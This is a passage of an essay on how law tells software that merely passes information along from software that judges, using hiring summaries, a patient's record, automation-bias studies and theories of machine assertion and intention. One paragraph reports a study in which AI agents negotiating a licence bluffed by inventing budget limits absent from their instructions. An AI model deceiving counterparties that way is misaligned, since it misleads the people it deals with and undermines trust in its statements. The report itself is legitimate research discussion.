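The five-line summary falls between these examples, and the closest guidance is about tools for judges. The Commission says a tool for retrieving case law generally isn't high-risk, but one that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarizes the text probably is. Yet it exempts a public case-law database that summarizes published decisions and search results, probably because those summaries aren't written for the case a judge is deciding.

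By that reasoning, a CV summary that would be the same for any employer could reasonably be exempt. A summary that compares the CV with the job description could not, because the Commission treats assessing compatibility with a job as high-risk. If the company passes neutral summaries to a second program that ranks applicants, the Commission would assess the two programs together.

One of the court examples is hard to reconcile with this approach. The Commission doesn't class software that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence as high-risk, because it supposedly organizes material without evaluating it. But a timeline of a disputed night depends on which events the software includes, much as the CV summary depends on which parts it keeps.

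The guidelines are still a draft. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

### California asks who reviewed it, and Colorado asks whether it mattered

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as employment, lending and health care. Technology substantially replaces a person if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

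An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a decision, for example by supplying a key factor, but the state's privacy agency dropped that wording in 2025. A summary can therefore change many decisions without coming under the rules, as long as somebody reviews it properly. A recruiter who reads only the five-line summary may not meet that condition, because the CV is plainly relevant.

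Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. That test never took effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, before the law was due to start in June 2026.

The new law applies when an output "materially influences" a decision. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that this may be a lower threshold than before, since a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. But the law firm ZwillGen lists affecting the outcome as a separate condition, which could narrow the law. If a recruiter would have rejected an applicant anyway, the company could argue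 that a low score made no difference.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* has a separate exclusion for technology used to "summarize, organize, or present information for human review". The exclusion doesn't apply if the system also produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The applicant could argue that "No employment from 2021 to 2024" is an inference, because the model derived it from dates. But leaving out her explanation isn't an inference, and the omission probably did more harm.

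The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. The four sets of rules would probably treat hiring software as follows:

| What the recruiter receives | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and dates copied from the CV | Not covered | Exempt | Not covered if the recruiter reviews the application | Exempt |
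| A five-line summary | Probably not covered | Uncertain | Not covered if the recruiter also considers the CV | Probably exempt |
| A summary ending in "weak fit" | Covered if employers nearly always follow it | High-risk | Not covered if the recruiter also considers the CV | Covered if it affects the outcome |
| A score that triggers automatic rejection | Covered | High-risk | Covered | Covered |

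### Counting the decisions that change

A company could estimate a summary's influence by comparing the decisions people make from the summary with those they make from the full source:

decision change = cases in which the two decisions differ ÷ all cases

Alessa and colleagues used a formula of the same form to measure how often summaries changed the tone of the original. They assumed that a change in tone affects readers. Counting decisions avoids that assumption but requires an experiment with people.

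Suppose recruiters would invite 100 of the 1,000 applicants to interview after reading the full CVs, and also 100 after reading the summaries. Twenty applicants have a career gap that they explain in the CV. With the summaries, ten of them lose an interview and ten other applicants gain one.

| Applicants | Number | Invited from the CV | Invited from the summary | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
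| With an explained gap | 20 | 12 | 2 | 10 (50%) |
| Everyone else | 980 | 88 | 98 | 10 (1%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 20 (2%) |

Ten of the twelve people with gaps who would have been interviewed lost their interviews, yet the vendor could truthfully say that its summaries changed only 2% of decisions and left the number of interviews the same. The harm to this group doesn't show in the average because the group is small, so a tester has to choose which groups to examine separately. Someone who compared only men with women might miss the problem.

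Recruiters also disagree with each other. If two recruiters who both read the full CV disagree about 8% of applicants, most of a 10% disagreement between a CV reader and a summary reader would exist without the summary. Showing each applicant to many recruiters makes the summary's effect clearer. If 70% of those who read the woman's CV would interview her, compared with 20% of those who read her summary, the summary lowered her chance of an interview by 50 percentage points.

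The measure doesn't show which decision was better. A summary that removes applicants' names might change decisions because recruiters can no longer guess anyone's ethnicity, and few people would count that as a fault.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A changed decision does less harm if the person notices the software's mistake in time. Researchers have given doctors deliberately wrong advice to test whether they notice.

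In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to identify the cause of patients' sudden breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. A standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw an image marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. These images should have helped clinicians notice the biased model's errors, but accuracy was only 2.3 points higher with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

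Training in AI may not stop people from relying on a model's wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Half received correct ChatGPT advice on six cases, and half received advice with errors in three of them. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the group with correct advice and 73.3% in the other.

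Experience seems to help people somewhat in catching an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%. Both groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct.

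Doctors don't accept everything a model tells them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 25 of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. The doctors with access scored 76% and those who used only conventional resources scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, so the doctors evidently didn't benefit from much of what it could have told them.

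These trials tested the effects of good and bad diagnostic advice, but none tested a summary with a fact left out. Omissions are harder to notice than bad advice, so they may be more dangerous than the trial results suggest.

### Few people open the sources

Web searches show what people do when nobody has asked them to check anything. The Pew Research Center followed 900 American adults in March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked one of its sources only 1% of the time and an ordinary result 8% of the time. They clicked ordinary results about twice as often on pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often after a page with a summary (26% compared with 16%).

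Pew didn't assign the summaries at random. Google shows them more often for some kinds of questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Later figures from the marketing agency Seer Interactive have a similar problem. Between mid-2024 and September 2025, the click rate on unpaid results fell by 61% for searches with AI overviews, but also by 41% for searches without them, so something besides the overviews was reducing clicks.

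A low click rate shows that links by themselves lead to very little checking, but it doesn't prove that people are careless. Someone who asks when a shop closes has little reason to read three web pages. In the German cases, Google argued that users could follow the links under its overviews, but Pew's data suggest that hardly any do.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

People can also adopt an opinion from software without asking for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those who used an assistant that suggested text favoring one side argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey also moved toward it.

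*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports similar changes on subjects such as the death penalty in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the effect, whereas warnings in the search-ranking experiments reduced the effect of a biased order.

Both teams measured opinions soon after people finished writing, so the changes may not last. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion found little effect, which is another reason for caution.

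None of the four laws fits this kind of influence well. Suppose the recruiter uses a writing assistant to write notes on each applicant, and the assistant keeps completing "She has" with "limited recent experience". The recruiter may come to believe this, but will remember the notes as their own assessment.

### When citations and explanations help

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people chatbot answers with relevant citations, random citations or none. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

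*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also made participants more cautious, so people may find a model's errors harder to notice when its explanation is consistent.

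Explanations work better when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. By that reasoning, a link to the exact line of a CV should help a recruiter more than a link to the whole document. FDA expects full study reports in its cancer-drug example, but these may help less than it hopes because they take so long to read.

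Reading more about a choice may also make people less sensitive to its wording, but the evidence is weak. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested six language models on choices such as saving 200 of 600 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When they instead described the certain option as 400 deaths, the share of answers in favor of it fell by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model.

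The gap shrank in all six models when they could first read two cards with details about the options. With four cards, it was only 4 points for GPT-4.1 but 66 points for GPT-4o-mini, which was larger than GPT-4o-mini's gap with no cards. Most of the cards also gave reasons to prefer the certain option, which could have reduced the gap without making the models less sensitive to wording.

The researchers gave similar choices to 198 students. Their decisions differed by 19 points between the two wordings when they had opened at most one card, with no clear difference when they had opened more. But the students chose how many cards to open, and careful people may read more and be less influenced by wording.

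### Rules that count on a reviewer

FDA's Criterion 4 requires software to let a doctor review the basis for a recommendation, while California's rules depend on whether somebody actually reviews the output. The trials suggest that a person can review the output and still miss a mistake. A better test would give reviewers some summaries with known omissions and count how many of those omissions they catch. It should also include sound summaries, since a reviewer who distrusts every summary would catch every error but save no time.

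Colorado has a stricter definition of review. Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* explains that a person who receives an unfavorable decision can ask for a trained reviewer who considers the "primary evidence" and does not default to the system's output. For the rejected applicant, the reviewer would open her CV and find the explanation on the second page.

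She would probably never get this review. Companies only have to offer it as far as is commercially reasonable, and only if the law covers their software. If the summarizer is exempt, the law doesn't require the company to tell her that software played any part in her rejection. The exemption assumes a recruiter will review the information, but doesn't require the recruiter to look beyond the summary.

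Requiring recruiters to read the full CV before rejecting anyone would prevent this, but with 1,000 applicants and 100 interviews they would have to read at least 900 CVs. If 60 summaries mentioned a career gap, recruiters could read only those 60 CVs and would probably restore most of the ten lost interviews. That works only if someone has already found that the summaries are unfair to people with gaps.

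## Five definitions of judgment, tested on the same cases

Colorado's law on hiring software depends on whether an output affects a recruiter's decision, while FDA's rules on medical data depend on what the software did to the data. Both are meant to separate judgment from merely handling information, but they define judgment differently. Five definitions cover most of the laws on medical devices, platforms, licensing and automated decisions.

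| Test | A system judges when... | Closest body of law |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | nobody could reconstruct the original from its output | Medical data rules, especially Europe's limit to lossless compression |
| Choice | its instructions allowed several outputs and it picked one | Medical data rules, especially FDA's "preset specification" |
| Voice | it asserts something itself instead of reporting what a source asserted | Platform liability |
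| Tailoring | it applies general knowledge to a particular person | Professional licensing |
| Influence | the recipient decides differently because of its output | EU and US state laws on automated decisions |

The choice test makes sense only if "instructions" means what a person asked for, such as "put the most relevant pages first", which many different rankings would satisfy. If the code counted as the instructions, most programs would never choose anything, because a program always follows its code.

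### The patient's record under each test

To apply the influence test, suppose the pneumonia patient's doctor would prescribe amoxicillin-clavulanate if nothing arrived from the old clinic, but would switch to levofloxacin after reading page 41. Suppose also that the doctor would read the whole file if it all arrived. The search misses page 41, the ranking puts it thirtieth, and the summary leaves out the reaction. The treatment software works from that summary, so it also favors amoxicillin-clavulanate.

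| Does the system judge when it... | Recovery | Choice | Voice | Tailoring | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the file | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Converts its format | No, if lossless | No, if preset | No | No | Yes |
| Searches for "allergy" | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ranks the pages | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Summarizes them | Yes | Yes | Usually | Unclear | No |
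| Lists treatments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends one drug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The recovery and choice tests give opposite answers about searching and ranking. A keyword search counts as judgment under the recovery test because it discards pages, but not under the choice test because it follows a fixed rule. Ranking gets the reverse results because the original order can be restored from the page numbers, but nobody specified the new order in advance. The choice test matches the device rules better here, since they probably treat a simple search as carrying and ranking as something more.

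Ranking is unclear under the voice test because putting a page first might amount to saying that it matters most. American appeals courts disagree about a similar question. Ranking is also unclear under the tailoring test, because software that sorts pages by relevance to pneumonia uses medical knowledge about this patient's illness, but only to arrange what other people wrote.

The influence test gives the least acceptable results. It counts forwarding the file as judgment, but it doesn't count recommending a dangerous drug as judgment, because the doctor would have prescribed that drug anyway.

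A defender of the test could instead compare the doctor's decision with the one they would make after reading the full record, as the formula for decision change does. Forwarding the file would then not count as judgment and the recommendation would, but only because the recommendation was wrong. If the software had found page 41 and recommended levofloxacin, the doctor would have made the same decision from the full record, so the recommendation wouldn't count. So influence is a poor definition of judgment, though it is a good reason to regulate a system more strictly.

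### A translation, a short list and a misleading quotation

Three harder cases separate the other tests. In each, suppose the output changes what the reader decides.

- A model translates a Spanish record into English faithfully, including a nurse's vague remark that penicillin disagreed with the patient.
- A hospital program shows the first ten of fifteen antibiotics in alphabetical order. Levofloxacin is eleventh.
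- An AI overview quotes the relative's accusation against the doctor word for word, but stops before the sentence that withdraws it.

| Does the system judge? | Recovery | Choice | Voice | Tailoring | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful translation | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| List cut off at ten | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Misleading quotation | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |

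The translation fails the recovery test because several Spanish sentences can have the same English translation, so nobody can recover the nurse's exact words. The test could require only that the meaning survive, but then someone has to judge whether it did. The choice test also counts the translation as judgment, which is reasonable because a translator must choose among many acceptable sentences. Still, most people would say a good interpreter passes on what someone else said.

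The program that shows ten antibiotics makes no choice, because its instructions allow only one list, but a person decided to stop the list at ten, perhaps without checking which drugs that would hide. The choice test misses such earlier decisions if we apply it only to the running program. The judge in the LegalZoom case did count the decisions that programmers had built into the software.

The tailoring test does worst on the quotation, finding no judgment because the overview applies no general knowledge to anyone. The voice test has a similar difficulty, since the overview attributes the words to the relative. But quoting someone isn't always neutral. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyzes a story in which a woman takes a stance toward her husband's words by repeating them. The voice test can count the withdrawn accusation as the overview's own assertion only if the test applies to what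 the overview conveys as a whole.

### Whose statement is it?

The voice test is easier to apply if we separate three roles that the word "speaker" combines. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) called them the animator, the author and the principal. The animator produces the sounds, the author selects the words and the sentiments, and the principal is "committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles. Someone who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator. Goffman's other example is the simultaneous translation of a politician's speech, where the politician is the principal but a speechwriter may be the author.

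A telephone line is an animator at most. A model that writes an AI overview is also an author, because it selects the words. The model is a poor candidate for principal, because nobody can sue it or hold it to a promise. The Munich and Berlin courts disagreed mainly about whether Google or the websites should count as the principal.

The appeals court in Hamm decided an easier case on May 12, 2026. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery", a title they didn't hold (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The court rejected the clinic's defense that the chatbot was a third party (DLA Piper, *The emerging common law of chatbots*, 2026). In Goffman's terms, the clinic was the principal of the sentence, although it neither animated nor authored it. The ruling was not yet final in early June.

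### Can a machine assert anything?

Some philosophers think a chatbot might make assertions itself. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take this possibility seriously. Being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function. A chatbot can also switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending, and it can defend or retract a claim when someone objects.

The objections are that a chatbot may not understand its words, may have no beliefs or intentions, may not keep track of what its listener thinks, and doesn't answer for what it says. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, emphasize the last objection, arguing that only something other people can sanction can make assertions and that current models don't qualify. Williams and Bayne quote Butlin and Viebahn's example of a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press its complaint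 button. The complaints improve its readings, but losing credibility isn't bad for the thermometer. Retraining a chatbot after complaints may not punish it either.

Another proposal is that a chatbot asserts things on someone else's behalf, like a child whose father sends her to buy flour. Williams and Bayne reply that a proxy who reads from a script only conveys another person's assertion, while a proxy who is free to interpret that person's views makes assertions too, so the original objections still apply. It is also unclear whom a general-purpose chatbot would be speaking for. The Hamm clinic's chatbot is a simpler case because the clinic put it on its own website to answer patients' questions.

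Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", comparable in some ways to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about their day. The philosophers Green and Michel, whom they quote, doubt that anything can be partly an assertion. Partial assertions would also be awkward in court, where a judge has to decide whether someone is liable for the statement.

*Testimony* is the philosophical term for learning something from another person's word. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the suggestion that a speaker's beliefs and intentions may make no difference to how listeners learn from a message. Its example is an airport announcement, which seems to inform passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer reads it. This is plausible for announcements, partly because the airport takes responsibility for them. But a doctor who trusts a colleague's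 summary also relies on the colleague's experience of seeing patients harmed by omissions and ability to explain why something isn't there. To trust a model's summary, the doctor needs evidence about how often such summaries are right.

A model might also pass along only the meaning that people put into their writing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start with a photocopier, whose copies of the word "Shakespeare" refer to the poet even if it made them by accident. They then imagine a program that swaps the names in existing sentences and produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Every part of that sentence gets its meaning from human writing, but no human may ever have made the claim. A model can therefore take all its meaning from its sources and still state something new, as Google's overview allegedly did when it added Wolf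 River Electric to a sentence about lawsuits. Lederman and Mahowald think the photocopier comparison becomes strained when models coin names for new things, because no earlier text used the names that way. They consider this some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, on the view that a system has them if they explain its behavior well.

If machines can't assert anything, the voice test taken literally implies that software never judges, even when it picks a patient's antibiotic. The test works better when applied to the principal, so that a system judges when someone other than the source has to answer for its output. But a court considering a new kind of product can't use that version without circular reasoning, because it is trying to decide who has to answer.

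### Intention without a mind

Saying that the overview chose its quotation to mislead suggests that somebody meant to deceive. But the model may have dropped the relative's second sentence only to save space, and perhaps nobody at the search company saw the result. This could matter in England, where the law of misrepresentation traditionally depends on human intention (Young, 2026, *When chatbots mislead*).

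Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind. Courts already attribute intentions to corporations. They also enforce agreements according to what people appeared to intend, as in a 1954 case about a man who said he had signed away his farm as a joke. Gervais and Nay would attribute the system's conduct to the people or companies behind it, depending on five factors:

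- how much the system decides for itself
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- how hard its behavior is to explain
- how risky or vulnerable the setting is

The factor about whether a system decides for itself is close to the choice test. Gervais and Nay measure it by the gap between what a person asked for and what the system did.

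They tested AI agents in two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a web server despite missing software, blocked permissions and other faults. It sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never substituted a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software license 100 times. They always reached agreement, and they bluffed, for example by inventing budget limits that weren't in their instructions.

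The bluffing is the more interesting result because nobody told the agents to do it. Sticking to an assigned goal is weaker evidence, since an agent that was only following instructions would do the same. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, generated and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human direction. Gervais and Nay present this as another sign of autonomy, but it is also a reason to want an independent replication. Nay also has a business interest in the subject, having founded and now running Norm Ai, which *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* (Nay, 2026) describes as building legal infrastructure for an economy of AI agents.

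Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the opposite premise, that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do. Gervais and Nay report them as saying that the law can either ascribe an intention to such entities or require reasonable behavior. The second approach seems simpler for the misleading quotation, because a judge could ask whether a careful company would have tested its system for dropped retractions, without having to find that anyone or anything meant to mislead. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) identifies a related problem in EU law, where a developer can count as intending an outcome because it was foreseeable. It calls this circular, and when intention is established that way, the word adds little to negligence.

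Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Artificial in "Artificial Intelligence"* that the word "intelligence" already encourages people to personify software and make misplaced assumptions about its intentions. Gervais and Nay say they aren't claiming that AI systems are conscious or should be legal persons. They argue that a court can attribute conduct for one purpose, such as a product liability claim, while the company remains responsible. This answers the worry about personhood well, but it doesn't help define judgment, because a person can intentionally forward a file without assessing anything in it.

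### The argument that there is no line

A more radical objection applies to all five tests, because it denies that carrying and judging can be separated at all:

1. Forwarding a file is carrying.
2. A series of steps leads from forwarding a file to recommending a drug, and each step differs only slightly from the last.
3. No slight difference turns carrying into judging.
4. Therefore recommending a drug is also carrying, and there is no line.

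The seven steps in the table don't satisfy premise 2, since going from a ranked list to a summary replaces nearly every sentence. But it's easy to construct a finer series, in which software returns all 60 ranked pages, then only the top 59, and so on down to one. If page 41 is ranked thirtieth, cutting the list from 30 pages to 29 removes it. That could be disastrous for the patient, but it hardly seems to be the point at which the software starts judging.

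This is a version of the sorites paradox. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a grain never seems to make one, so a million grains aren't a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the same reasoning works backward. Someone who starts from the premise that recommending a drug is judging can reverse the steps and conclude that forwarding a file is judging. The argument can't be sound in both directions, and the most common replies reject a premise, in this case premise 3.

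Philosophers disagree about why that premise fails. Some believe that even a vague word has an exact boundary, but that nobody can know where it is. Others, called supervaluationists, consider every reasonable way of making the word exact and count a statement as true if it holds on all of them. By that test, it is true that forwarding a file is carrying information and that recommending a drug is judging. It is also true that the line falls somewhere, even though each way of making the word exact puts it in a different place.

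We don't need either theory to see that the conclusion doesn't follow. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* describes the line-drawing fallacy as inferring, from the lack of a definite line between two things, that they don't differ. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, points out that Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly wasn't, although no exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else.

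Adding a middle category doesn't remove the vagueness, because the middle category has unclear borders too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which separates day from night but has no sharp beginning. Britain's targeted support, which lies between guidance and personal advice, has the same problem.

Legislators can choose a cut-off, as they do with a voting age. When they haven't, judges still have to decide the case, and *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) describes resolving such disputes as an independent duty of judges. A cut-off will treat some nearly identical products differently, and companies will design around it, as developers did when they added treatment options to avoid the FDA's 2022 position on software that gives a single answer. Any exact rule has these drawbacks, so they don't show that the distinction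 is meaningless.

### One answer that does several things

A harder problem is that one system can both carry and judge within a single answer. Suppose the doctor asks a model about antibiotics and it replies:

"Page 41 says, 'Throat closed up after penicillin.' No other page mentions a reaction. Amoxicillin-clavulanate contains a penicillin. Give levofloxacin."

The opening sentence is a quotation, the next summarizes 59 pages, the one about amoxicillin-clavulanate could come from the drug's label, and the last is a recommendation. The answer as a whole therefore has no single place in the table of seven steps. The replies about vagueness don't help here, because the difficulty doesn't come from any one sentence being a borderline case.

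People do this too. Goffman described how the same person can "change hats" during a committee meeting while producing and choosing their own words. Speakers usually signal a change with a phrase such as "she said", but, as Goffman noted, they can leave it out when the listener has just asked what someone said. The reader of an AI answer may have no such clue. If the model leaves out "Page 41 says", the doctor can't tell whether the statement about the patient's throat is a nurse's observation or the model's inference.

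A court can often assess a mixed answer one sentence at a time. The quotation from page 41 is accurate even if the model is wrong that no other page mentions a reaction. But sentences can together imply something that none of them states. If the company deletes "Give levofloxacin", the doctor will still understand that amoxicillin-clavulanate is unsafe for this patient, because the model put the patient's reaction beside a fact about the drug. Under the tailoring test, that combination is a judgment. A voice test applied to each sentence separately could miss it, since the nurse wrote one of the sentences and the drug's manufacturer may have written the other.

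The FDA's function-by-function approach works when separate modules display the patient's record and recommend treatment. It is much harder to apply when one model does both in response to whatever the doctor types, because a regulator can't examine sentences before the model has written them. The regulator then has to decide how to regulate a product that usually quotes the record and sometimes recommends treatment.
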